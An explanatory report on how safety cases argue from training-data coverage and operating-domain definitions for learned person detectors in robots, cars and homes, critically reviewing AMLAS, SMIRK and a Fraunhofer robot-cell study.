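# Dataset coverage and operating-domain arguments for machine-learned human detection

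## What is a person detector in a safety function, and what does a coverage argument claim?

A person detector is software that takes in sensor data, usually camera images, and reports whether people are present and where. Machines that share space with people need one, or something that does the same job. Factories have long used simpler devices for this, such as fences with interlocked gates, light barriers, and laser scanners that stop a machine when anything enters a fixed zone. As Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, such zone systems treat every object as a human. This is cautious, but it loses production time because the robot halts for passing vehicles as well as workers.

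Learned detectors appeal to developers because they can tell people from other objects. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, is prototyping a camera-based detector that distinguishes people from automated guided vehicles, so that a robot in a production cell can work faster. NVIDIA, the chip maker, offers software in which cameras mounted on the building detect workers and a separate controller sends stop signals to robots. NVIDIA says the same software can also mute a forklift's onboard safety system while nobody is in the loading area. If the cameras miss a worker there, the onboard system may be muted when the worker needs it.

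### From camera image to stopped arm

For example, a ceiling camera above a robot arm in a production hall might send 25 images, or frames, per second to a neural network, a program whose numerical settings come from examples instead of from a programmer. The network returns boxes around possible people, each with a score between 0 and 1. The controller ignores every box that scores below a detection threshold set by the developer, such as 0.5. When one of the remaining boxes overlaps the arm's zone, the controller brakes the arm. The chain from lens to brake is a safety function, meaning a control function whose failure raises the risk of injury.

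The examples are divided into a training set and a test set. In the training images, human labellers have drawn a box around each person, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its boxes roughly match theirs. The test set consists of other labelled images, which the developer keeps out of training and uses to count errors. A miss is a person at risk whom the detector does not report. A false alarm is a report of a person who is not there, such as when the detector mistakes a coat on a hook for a person. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

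Safety arguments concentrate on misses because a miss leaves the arm moving with a worker inside its reach, while a false alarm only stops it unnecessarily. But frequent false alarms give workers a reason to defeat the safeguard, and the current edition of the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 requires designers to keep that incentive small, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). So a developer cannot simply lower the detection threshold until the misses disappear.

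Timing matters as much as detection. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) calculates the separation needed between the edge of the monitored zone and the hazard for a conventional three-dimensional sensor mounted above a robot. It assumes a person walking at 1,600 mm per second and a total response time of 0.3 seconds, in which the person covers 480 mm. Adding 850 mm for an outstretched arm, 50 mm for measurement error and 200 mm for the size of object the sensor can reliably detect gives a separation of 1,580 mm. If a neural network needs ten extra frames to find the person, the response takes another 0.4 seconds, and the person walks a further 640 mm that this separation does not include.

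So a miss rate means little without its unit. A per-frame rate treats each image with someone in the zone as one trial, and a miss means that the detector reported nobody. A per-person rate treats each labelled person in each image as one trial. If two workers stand in the zone and the detector finds only one, the arm still stops, but this counts as a miss per person and not per frame. A per-approach rate treats each worker's entry into the zone as one trial, and a miss means that the detector did not report the worker in time for the arm to stop.

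Of the three units, the approach is the closest to injury, and results in the other two do not convert reliably into it. Suppose a worker spends four seconds in the zone, which makes 100 frames, and the detector misses him in ten of them. The per-frame miss rate is 10% whether those ten are scattered through the later part of the visit, when the arm has already stopped, or are the first ten, when the arm may hit him. Successive frames are also not independent trials, since a worker crouching with his back to the camera looks almost the same a twenty-fifth of a second later. Thumm and colleagues had this problem when they tested a system that predicts human movement from 50 past poses. Because consecutive test cases shared 49 of the 50 poses, the researchers computed their statistics from a much smaller effective number of cases.

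### How often the safety function may fail

Machinery standards limit a safety function's dangerous failure rate, the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a, the least demanding, to e. The designer determines the required level from the severity of the possible injury, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could still get out of the way. The accident insurers' research institute gives the hourly ranges (IFA, 2017). PL b corresponds to a rate of at least 3 × 10⁻⁶ and below 10⁻⁵, and PL d to a rate of at least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶. The upper limit of PL d is equivalent to one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. Robots that work alongside people commonly need PL d, according to Thumm and colleagues.

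If every missed approach counts as a dangerous failure, the rate of dangerous failures is the number of approaches per hour times the share the detector misses. At ten approaches an hour, the arm meets the PL d limit only if the detector misses fewer than one approach in ten million. For PL b, the figure is one in a million. For their movement predictor, Thumm and colleagues multiply the number of control cycles per hour by the probability that a prediction fails and the probability that a failed prediction ends in an unsafe contact. The last factor depends on how people behave around the robot, so the same software would have a different rate in a different workplace. Their result holds for a simulated workplace in which somebody is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour.

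The hourly limit suits parts that wear out, such as relays, which fail at random at a rate the manufacturer can state. A network does not wear out, and if it misses a worker in a silver heat-protection suit today, it will probably miss him tomorrow in the same light. IFA uses the term "systematic" for faults, including software faults, that a system has contained since its design. For these, the standard prescribes measures to avoid and control faults, in addition to the hourly limit. Most of a detector's misses appear to be systematic. But the measures assume ordinary software, and DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. The developer of the robot cell must therefore meet the hourly limit without a prescribed way to show that a learned detector does so.

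### Data in place of a specification

An engineer can write down what a conventional sensor must detect. The standards for laser and stereo-camera devices define a test piece for detecting a human body, with a diameter of at most 200 mm, and an inspector can place one in the zone and see whether the machine stops. There is no equivalent test piece for a detector that must recognise people, because a worker may be standing, kneeling, half behind a crate or inside a suit that hides the face and limbs, and any rule that covers all of these will also cover some coats and trolleys.

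Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, centre their analysis of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, on this difficulty. They argue that rules can only partly define a category such as "pedestrian", so examples are needed as well. ISO 26262 assumes that every safety requirement has a complete specification against which engineers can check each stage of the design. Weighting the standard's recommended methods by how strongly it recommends them, Salay and Czarnecki found that about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods cannot be used without a specification. That calculation assumes that engineers can understand the program's inner workings, which they mostly cannot do with a neural network. The figures are for cars, but a person detector in a factory lacks a complete specification for the same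 reason.

Data fills the gap. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues write in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a study of a robot cell much like this one, that "the training data represent the specification". Salay and Czarnecki deny that a training set is an adequate substitute. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set covers only those it contains. For example, the rule "stop for any object wider than 200 mm" determines what should happen with objects nobody has ever tested, but ten thousand photographs of workers don't determine what should happen with the next worker. The first position seems right as a description of what developers do, and the second as a criticism of it. The coverage argument is meant to answer that criticism by adding a general description of the conditions of use and tying the data to it.

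The description starts with the operating domain, often called the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions under which the detector is meant to work. For the robot arm, these might be this hall, electric lighting, a camera at six metres and trained staff only. People and scenes vary within the domain, and each listed way they vary is an attribute with a set of values. Suppose the developer lists posture (upright, crouching, lying), clothing (ordinary workwear, high-visibility vest, full protective suit), light (bright, dim) and load (empty-handed, carrying a box). A cell is one combination of values, such as crouching and dim light. Combining all four attributes gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cells. The developer may remove the six in which someone lies on the floor and carries a box, which leaves 30. Removing them is a judgement, since a worker who has fallen while still holding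 the box belongs in one of those six.

In such a scheme, data are complete if they contain every relevant value and combination in the operating domain, and representative if they follow the frequencies expected in operation. A test set with 100 images for each of the 30 cells is complete with respect to the list but quite unrepresentative, because workers hardly ever lie on the floor. A test set of 3,000 approaches drawn at random from a year's operation is representative but probably incomplete. If one approach in 10,000 ends with the worker on the floor, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no such case. Salay and Czarnecki likewise warn that even a representative training set may contain too few dangerous cases, because these are often rare.

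The choice greatly changes the measured miss rate. Suppose the detector misses one in 1,000 people who are upright or crouching, and half of those who are lying down. People lying down fill six of the 30 cells, so the evenly filled test set gives a miss rate of about 10%. In operation, where people rarely lie down, the rate is about 0.1%. To calculate failures per hour from the evenly filled set, the developer must first weight each cell by its exposure, which is how often the cell occurs in operation. But a developer who saw only the 0.1% figure would not know that a worker who falls beside the arm has an even chance of going undetected. A developer needs both kinds of data, or one complete set and good estimates of exposure, which are hard to obtain for rare cells.

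### The argument in five steps

With these terms the coverage argument can be set out in order, each step with the inference it needs.

1. The developer bounds the operating domain. This helps only if the hall stays within the bounds, or if something reliably stops the arm when it does not.
2. The developer lists the attributes by which people and scenes vary in the domain. The inference is that whatever causes the detector to miss people is on the list.
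3. The training and test data span the attributes, with images in every permitted cell. One has to infer that the images in a cell are typical of that cell and that their labels are correct.
4. The detector performs well on the test data. For this to count, the test images must be numerous enough and not near-copies of training images, and the miss rate must be in a unit that bears on injury.
5. Therefore the detector is safe in the domain. This takes an inference from the tested images to all the untested ones, and a further one from images to approaches and hours.

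Developers can measure how thoroughly the data span the attributes, and several formulas exist for this. These formulas don't test the argument's inferences, and the first four steps can all be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose the company repaints the floor the same blue as its overalls. The hall, the lighting and the staff still match the domain description, every cell has its images, and the test result was excellent. But the detector begins to miss people, because nobody had listed the contrast between clothing and floor as an attribute.

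Developers have partial remedies. NVIDIA's software includes a monitor that flags images unlike the training data, for instance after the lights dim, and then returns the robot to its onboard safety functions. This supports the assumption that operation stays within the domain, to the extent that the monitor works. Developers can also add an attribute to the list once testing has exposed a weakness, as Kurzidem and colleagues recommend, but this only addresses weaknesses that have been found.

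The final inference has no equally direct remedy. With older devices, engineers can learn about torsos from a test with a 200 mm cylinder because a torso blocks a light beam just as the cylinder does. Shape and reflectivity complicate this inference for some sensors, as DGUV notes, but the link between test piece and person is still physical. Nothing comparable links a hundred images of crouching workers in dim light to the next crouching worker. If the images are a random sample of such approaches, statistics provides a link, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. If the developer staged or hand-picked them, the argument depends on the network responding similarly to images that people would sort into the same cell. People sort by posture and clothing, but the network's errors may depend on other features.

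## How do written safety cases argue from data coverage?

Developers argue from data coverage in a safety case, a document that sets out a claim about a system's safety in a stated setting, with the reasoning and evidence for it. Two detailed public cases cover human detectors for cars, and both follow a method from the University of York. A third study, closer to machinery, covers a robot cell. It takes its sequence of steps from ISO/PAS 8800, a document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, because machinery has no equivalent yet.

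### From tolerable misses to a list of images

The York method is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. The developer sets the scope of the argument, turns the safety requirements into requirements on the learned model, gathers data, trains the model, verifies it on data not used in training, and checks it inside the whole system. Each stage has a template argument, in which the developer breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test report, supports each one.

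Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must stop at stop signs. The developer first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs along those miles gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera films each sign in many frames, so the developer can then work out how many of those frames the detector must find it in. Paterson and colleagues arrive at 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Starting from tolerable harm and deriving the detection requirement from it seems right to me, but they give no numbers for the intermediate steps, so a reader cannot check the 95%.

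Their next step, replacing the requirement with a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, is less convincing. This score combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit. They accept that the developer must show that this threshold satisfies the original requirements. That may be difficult, because a detector can raise its score by drawing tighter boxes while missing more signs. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend counting misses directly instead of relying on this score in safety work, because a high value can hide systematic errors.

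The developer also lists the conditions under which the model must maintain its performance. The stop-sign example has six conditions (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage), each with three or four levels. The developer derives the data requirements from this list and the safety requirements, and groups them under four headings.

- Relevant data come from the right kind of place and the right kind of camera. A set of German photographs, for instance, has to lose any signs that do not exist in Britain.
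- Complete data contain all the listed conditions. The example demands images for every viable combination of the six, of which there are 1,728 before the developer removes impossible ones (arithmetic from the listed levels).
- Balanced data contain enough examples of each class of object, and in this example an equal number of every road sign.
- Accurate data have correct labels, with boxes that enclose the whole sign.

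None of the four requires the data to match how often things occur in real operation. Relevance comes closest, but in the example it only excludes images of the wrong kind. Balance may even conflict with this, since a car encounters some signs far more often than others.

AMLAS also sets different requirements for training and verification data. The verification data must be relevant and accurate but need not be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues want people outside the development team to fill them with realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it also means that the miss rate on the verification data is a poor estimate of the miss rate on the road, and that most of the coverage argument concerns the training data.

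The stop-sign example is an illustration, so it has no test result. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the four criteria from a safety perspective as an open question. A developer can therefore meet all four without knowing how much safer the detector has become.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, applied an earlier version of the York process to pedestrian detection. They claim that a self-driving car will stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The operating domain is British roads in daylight and variable weather, and they assume that people step into the road only at crossings.

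From 50 metres away, the detector must identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It must locate them to within 50 centimetres and should not miss any of them in more than one frame in five. The one-in-five limit depends on the rest of the car, because the camera takes 30 images a second and the software that receives the detections ignores single-frame changes. The 50 metres is meant to be the comfortable stopping distance for a car at 60 km/h. At the assumed braking rate, that distance works out to about 25 metres, so the requirement appears cautious.

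The data requirements are much vaguer. The images must include a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, distances and levels of occlusion (how much of a person is hidden). Gauerhof and colleagues list what should vary, including age, size, gait, pose and the number of people. But they attach no number to "sufficient", so two assessors could disagree about whether the same data passes.

Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, against each requirement. The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so they lack some types of British crossing. They show nobody running and no people with disabilities. They also show no umbrellas or waterproof jackets, which the researchers thought important given the British climate. Most of the pedestrians are very close to the car, although the requirement applies at 50 metres. The documentation does not explain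 how the labels were checked. As they had expected, Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that JAAD is not sufficient for their purpose.

I think this is the strongest part of the study. With a written list, a developer can identify specific shortcomings that somebody can fix, rather than say only that the data set is large. But the list doesn't show which shortcomings matter. It includes umbrellas because the researchers thought about British weather, and no test showed that umbrellas cause misses. Intuition about weather may be a poor guide to what causes misses. The detector's miss rate for small, fully visible pedestrians was 39% in scenes with snow on the ground, against 47% in the whole data set. Snow may provide a plain background, or those videos may have been easier for some other reason.

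These percentages are log-average miss rates, which measure the share of people a detector misses, averaged over settings that range from few false alarms to many. The rate was 29% for everyone taller than 50 pixels in the image. The 47% applies to people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, who are generally farther away and so more like the case the requirement is about. The rate rose to 62% for people in that height range who were more than three quarters hidden.

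The limit of one missed frame in five applies to one person followed through successive frames, so these results can't be compared with it, even though they look poor beside it. JAAD's labels would allow a test of the limit, which is the only requirement that connects frames to what the car does, but Gauerhof and colleagues lacked the software to run that test and left it for later.

### SMIRK: a complete case for a very small world

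In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS to produce a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. When the simulated radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a person.

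The safety case deliberately covers a very small operating domain so that it could be completed. The domain is a rural single-lane road on a clear day with the sun overhead, where the car drives at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even for this domain, the case required 34 separate items of documentation and evidence.

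Borg and colleagues also removed the word "sufficient" from the data requirements they took from the crossing study. The images must show pedestrians from every angle, at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, at speeds from standing to 15 km/h, and of every type found in the domain. Scripts moved eight virtual people through 616 scenarios each, on a regular grid of speeds, angles and positions, for a total of 4,928. Few developers of real systems could get such even coverage. But the team took its list of pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue of figures. The data contain every type of person in the domain because the domain is limited to people the simulator can draw, and in it all the children are boys and all the road workers are men.

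The team used different human figures, from a set of eight, for training and final verification, so that the detector would be tested on people it had never seen. The training data include a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business dress. The final verification data include a woman in business dress, a child and a construction worker. This is a fair test of whether learning carries over to new people, but it also means that the training data include no children or construction workers, even though the data as a whole cover both.

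The requirements include numerical limits on misses. Within 50 metres, the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians, counted per image. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. The team adapted such thresholds from earlier papers and tried them out in the simulator, rather than deriving them from a tolerable number of collisions. A miss means that the detector drew no box at all, so a badly placed box around a real person does not count.

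On the verification data, the network by itself had a miss rate of 0.18% within 50 metres (165 misses), far below the limit. Borg and colleagues also reported results for slices of the data. One slice holds the 1,031 images in which the person's box touches the edge of the picture because the person is entering or leaving the view. The network missed 16% of these, about 90 times the overall rate. That is also exactly 165 misses, so it seems that every close-range miss involved somebody cut off by the edge of the image. The paper labels this slice "occluded", though nothing ever stands in front of anyone in its domain.

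SMIRK has a second network that rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a cone or a pyramid. This filter reduced the false reports within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It also raised the misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The slices show whom the filter rejected:

| Person in the verification images | Images with this person | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the filter |
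|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business dress | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

These counts from Borg and colleagues cover all distances, and almost all of the child's misses happened beyond 80 metres, where the requirements no longer apply. The published slice for the construction worker is labelled "males", but he is the only adult man in the verification data. He accounts for 92% of the misses that the filter added (calculated from the counts). The network had recognised him almost every time, but the filter then discarded the result, probably because the training data included nobody dressed like him.

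This matters for factories, where most people wear work clothes. How a monitor handles an unfamiliar image also depends on which error is worse. Borg and colleagues judged that needless emergency braking could kill and that the driver could do nothing about it, so SMIRK does not brake for what it doesn't recognise. A robot arm can usually stop without hurting anyone, so its monitor should stop the arm when an image is unfamiliar.

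With the filter, SMIRK still met the 7% limit, at 3.2%. It missed the pedestrian more than once in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit used in the published comparison but not the 1% limit stated in the requirement.

The team then ran the whole system through 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In both, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres in front of the car, so the collisions were due to braking distance, not detection.

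Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case does not cover people who sit or lie on the road. They also identify the simulated data as a weak source of negative examples, meaning things that are not people, because the simulator supplied only plain shapes such as cubes and cones. A larger problem is whether results from simulated people hold for real ones, and the case contains no evidence on this.

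### A robot cell with three ceiling cameras

The Fraunhofer IKS study, a white paper from 2026, is the most recent of these and the closest to machinery. Kurzidem and colleagues describe a detector still in development and do not claim that it is ready for use.

The top requirement in their safety case is that a forceful collision between the robot arm and a person must be improbable. From this they derive that the detector must have a "sufficiently low" miss rate within the operating domain, which they interpret as PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They acknowledge that this step lacks a firm basis. They think nobody can yet derive definite performance requirements for a learned model from a safety goal, so they recommend that developers start with an incomplete specification and improve it in rounds.

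The data requirement is that collection should systematically explore every entry in the domain description. The team built a laboratory version of a production hall with the arm in the middle. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one may be visible to another. The team then looked for situations in which common detection software performs poorly and recorded more of each one they found. They labelled the images themselves.

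The resulting test set has 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people, about three in each frame. The detector missed 1,897 of them, which gives a miss rate per person of about 25%. Kurzidem and colleagues stress that the set contains difficult examples on purpose, including people who are completely covered. They sort the safety-critical situations they found into three groups:

- Occlusion, for instance when a worker carries a box that hides most of him from one camera.
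- Unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe. Most public data sets show people standing or walking, which biases a detector towards upright bodies.
- Unexpected appearance, such as a fire protection suit, because many training sets contain little protective clothing.

For a factory, this list is probably more useful than the 25% figure, because it names situations that occur in ordinary work and that a developer elsewhere could test for right away.

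### The nine-frame calculation

A miss rate of 25% is far too high for PL b, so Kurzidem and colleagues consider combining frames over time. If the detector misses a person with probability 0.2518 in each frame, independently of the other frames, it misses that person in *n* consecutive frames with probability 0.2518ⁿ. They look for the smallest *n* that brings this below 10⁻⁵. Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is slightly too high. Nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, so they conclude that nine frames suffice.

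For this to work, the arm must stop if the detector finds a person in even one of the nine frames. The car's software in the crossing study does the opposite and ignores a change that lasts for one frame. A developer can use successive frames to catch more people or to suppress false alarms, but improving one worsens the other. Waiting for nine frames also delays the stop. At 25 frames per second, a walking worker covers a calculated 576 mm in that time.

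A more basic problem is that the result, 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, is a probability for one person in one run of nine frames, or at best for one approach, while the limit for PL b is a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. At 60 approaches an hour, the result implies about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, which is 24 times the limit, or one failure in roughly 4,100 hours (arithmetic on the study's figure, not a result of the study). On paper this is easy to fix, because a run of twelve frames would bring the rate below the limit.

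The 0.2518 miss rate is also a poor starting point, because it depends on how many hard examples the team chose to record. If they had added another 7,532 people, all standing upright in good light, and the detector had found every one, the miss rate would have halved and six frames would have been enough, with the same detector. In normal operation the miss rate per frame may well be much lower than 25%, so this error could make the calculation too pessimistic.

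The assumption of independence has the opposite effect, and I think it invalidates the calculation. Kurzidem and colleagues say the method works only if the frames are statistically independent, which they equate with having no systematic errors. But the three groups of failures in the same study are systematic errors, so the condition does not hold for this detector.

Suppose the worker tying his shoe crouches still for nine frames. The images are almost identical, so if the network misses him in the first, it will very probably miss him in the ninth. The chance of nine misses is then about the same as the chance of one, which could be well above 25% for a pose the detector handles badly.

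The calculation fails in less extreme cases too. Suppose the detector misses half of the workers in half of their frames and almost never misses the others, so the average miss rate is about 25%. The probability of nine misses in a row for a worker picked at random is then ½ × 0.5⁹, or about one in 1,000. This is 240 times the calculated figure, even though the frames of any one worker are independent. In general, if *p* is the miss rate for a particular worker, the developer needs the average of *p*⁹ over all workers. This is always larger than the ninth power of the average miss rate, unless all workers are equally easy to detect.

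The result therefore depends on how often the detector keeps missing someone who approaches. At 60 approaches an hour, PL b allows one such approach in six million. A test set of 2,520 frames is too small to demonstrate so low a rate, and adding frames to the window does not help detect a worker who stays crouched.

The team's remedies at least address the right problem, because they add sources of information that may fail in different situations. The three cameras are meant to deal with occlusion, and a conventional motion detector is meant to deal with unusual poses. The motion detector does not learn from examples, so it probably doesn't share the network's bias towards upright bodies. But it responds to movement, so it may miss a worker who crouches still or has collapsed. For unexpected appearance, Kurzidem and colleagues suggest more varied training data and techniques for adapting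 a network to new conditions. They leave the evaluation of the remedies to the next round of development. The cameras and the motion detector could both miss a motionless worker in a fire protection suit, unless the new training data include someone like him.

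## How is the operating domain bounded in factories and in homes?

If a detector keeps missing workers in fire protection suits, its developer can collect more images of them or declare in the description of the operating domain that nobody wears such a suit near the robot. The rest of the coverage argument depends on this description, because the developer gathers data and counts misses only for conditions inside the domain.

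Kurzidem and colleagues arranged theirs on the pattern of PAS 1883, a 2020 specification for describing where automated road vehicles may operate. It has three parts:

- The environment includes light level, temperature and particles in the air. The team left out noise and assumed that other measures deal with vibration and electromagnetic interference.
- The scenery is the production hall itself, with its background, its fixed structures and the places where something may hide a person or cast a shadow.
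- The dynamic elements are whatever moves, which here means people, vehicles and the things people carry.

The team based the limits on existing standards. Two of them classify climate and other environmental conditions, ISO 7250-1 covers measurements of the human body, and ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots, served as a guide to how fast people move. Limits like these save the developer from inventing numbers, and an assessor will probably accept them. But they are most precise for the variations that give the network the least difficulty. A hall looks much the same at 15°C and 30°C, but a crouching worker looks quite different from an upright one. Kurzidem and colleagues name no standard for posture or clothing, so developers have to write those lists from their own experience.

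### One entry for a factory and its counterpart for a home

The Fraunhofer team published one entry of its description in full, the one on how fast people move. The factory column below follows that entry, and the home column is a constructed counterpart for a robot that does housework.

| Field | Factory | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the domain | Dynamic element | Dynamic element |
| Aspect | Human person | Human person |
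| Category | Speed of movement | Speed of movement |
| Limits | Walking 1,600 mm/s; arms and legs 2,000 mm/s; acceleration 2,000 mm/s² | No comparable limit, since children run indoors and people trip |
| Assumption | The limits apply to all personnel whom the safety function protects, and these are trained workers | Anyone in the building may come near, including guests, and nobody has training |

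The maximum speed assumed for people determines how early the detector must find them. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the separation that DGUV calculated for a walking person is 420 mm too short for someone running at 3,000 mm per second. The arm can hit the runner even if the detector finds him in every frame. An employer can forbid running and reprimand people who do it, but this doesn't work on a four-year-old, so the developer of a home robot has to assume that people move faster, slow the robot down or make contact harmless.

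### What a factory can and cannot control

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a committee draft, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that is closed to the public or restricts public access. An ISO working draft for other industrial mobile robots uses the same definition. In such a workplace, the employer decides who can enter, what people wear, how the space is lit and where the cameras are mounted.

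Each of these decisions makes the domain smaller. The robot-arm example has 36 cells for posture, clothing, light and load. If the employer bans full protective suits from the area and keeps it brightly lit, 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 12 cells remain. The developer can then collect three times as many images for each cell at the same cost.

The employer cannot control everything. Visitors, contractors and lorry drivers seeking a signature still enter restricted areas, and none of them has had the training that the domain description assumes. Staff may also rearrange the hall over a weekend.

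The hardest case is probably a worker who collapses beside the arm, because no rule can prevent that. He also needs the detector most, because he can't get out of the way. If a developer leaves people lying down out of the domain because they are rare, the domain excludes this worker.

### Which limits disappear at home

Almost none of the employer's decisions has an equivalent in a home. The people there may be infants, children or adults, and they sit, crouch and lie down as well as stand. A person lying on the floor of a production hall is an emergency, but at home children play on the floor and some adults exercise there. People wear ordinary clothes or costumes, or lie under a blanket that hides everything except a foot. The light may be daylight, one lamp or almost nothing. Three body sizes, four postures, three coverings and three light levels give 108 combinations, not counting wheelchairs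 or walking frames.

Homes also contain images of people. A television shows human figures, sometimes at life size, and a robot that halts for each of them will soon annoy its owner. If the developer trains the network to ignore people on screens, it may also ignore a child standing in front of the television. A mirror causes a different error because it shows a real person in the wrong place. If someone is visible to the robot's camera only in a mirror, the detector may place her behind the wall when she is beside the robot's arm.

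A developer could try to exclude some of this through written instructions, as the makers of robot vacuum cleaners do. Philips (2021) limits one of its models to indoor use and tells owners to keep it away from fireplaces, showers and swimming pools. Children aged eight or over may use it with supervision or instruction, but owners must keep it out of reach of younger children and keep pets away from it. In its undated *Safety Information*, SwitchBot asks owners to supervise children and pets whenever the device is running. Under an undated manual for another floor cleaner, also headed *Safety Information*, owners must keep children and pets at a safe distance while it operates.

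The household has to enforce these domain limits. That may be good enough for a small machine that sweeps the floor. A robot with arms is more dangerous, and a family that buys one for housework expects it to work while they are at home.

In an article about NEO, a humanoid robot that 1X is developing for homes, the trade publication The Robot Report similarly contrasts trained personnel in factories with the consumers, children and pets in homes. According to the article, NEO weighs 29.9 kg and can lift 69.8 kg. It has a soft body made of a polymer lattice, and tendons drive its joints with little energy. A soft body reduces the harm from a collision with anyone, including a person the detector has missed. For homes, this seems a sounder starting point than a list of permitted people, though it helps little if the robot drops something heavy or falls over.

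### Two standards with a border between them

ISO is writing separate safety standards for factories and homes. ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014, covers service robots, including those for personal use. ISO registered the final draft of a second edition for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026. According to its abstract, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots, and does not cover industrial uses.

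ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that fall over without active control, such as humanoids, including misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. ISO excludes household robots from its scope and points to ISO 13482 for them. The standard was at the committee draft stage in June 2026. According to the February 2026 ZDNet Korea report *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, is aiming for publication around May 2028. Franklin said that humanoids are on the border between the existing standards for industrial and service robots, and that the committee is defining the scope carefully to avoid overlap. She also mentioned a new ISO working group on data sets for humanoid robots, which she expects to discuss what data these robots need to be safe.

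A family that buys a walking robot before 2028 will probably do so before even the factory rules exist. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that the main safety standards lag behind the technology.

### Tests by age

If children are inside the domain, the developer has to show that the detector finds them. Tests on street images give reason for concern. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of images from cars, in which two annotators had marked each clearly visible person as an adult or a child. On average, the miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap between men and women was 1.19 points, and the gap between people with lighter and darker skin was 0.44 points. When Li and colleagues sorted the images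 by time of day, the gap between children and adults was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night.

The test included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so occlusion does not explain the result. Size in the image may explain part of it, because children are shorter and Gauerhof and colleagues found that a detector missed small figures more often. In the SMIRK simulation, too, almost all the misses of the child occurred beyond 80 metres. If size is the main cause, the gap should narrow when the camera is a few metres away, as it usually is indoors. It may not narrow if the cause is that the training images contain few children.

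The sample also has only 591 labelled children, against 19,524 adults. The set filmed only at night has 68 children, so the increase after dark is much less certain than the overall gap. The figures date from 2023 and cover detectors that were already well known by then. They show that a gap of this size has occurred in respected software, but they don't measure the gap in current products.

An average over all people hides such a gap when children are rare. Suppose a detector misses 10% of adults and 30% of children. If children make up 3% of the test set, as in these street images, the overall miss rate is 10.6%, close to the rate for adults. In a home where children make half of the approaches, the same detector's miss rate is 20%. A developer who reuses street data for a home therefore needs separate miss rates for children and adults, and needs to know how often each group is exposed.

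### A domain computed from records

So far, experts have defined the domain by writing down what they expect, and have then collected data to match. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead compute the domain from records of operation.

Each record is a point described by numbers, such as speed and altitude. Around each point the method places a bell-shaped function whose value is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. If αᵢ(x) is the value that the i-th function has at a new condition x, the affinity of x to the domain is

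α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Affinity is near 1 for a condition close to any recorded one and near 0 for a condition far from all of them. A new condition counts as inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The bells are wide where records lie close together and narrow around isolated records, so a single odd record adds little to the domain. Engineers can also enter conditions known to be outside the domain, and the method shrinks the nearby bells until the affinity of those conditions falls below a set limit.

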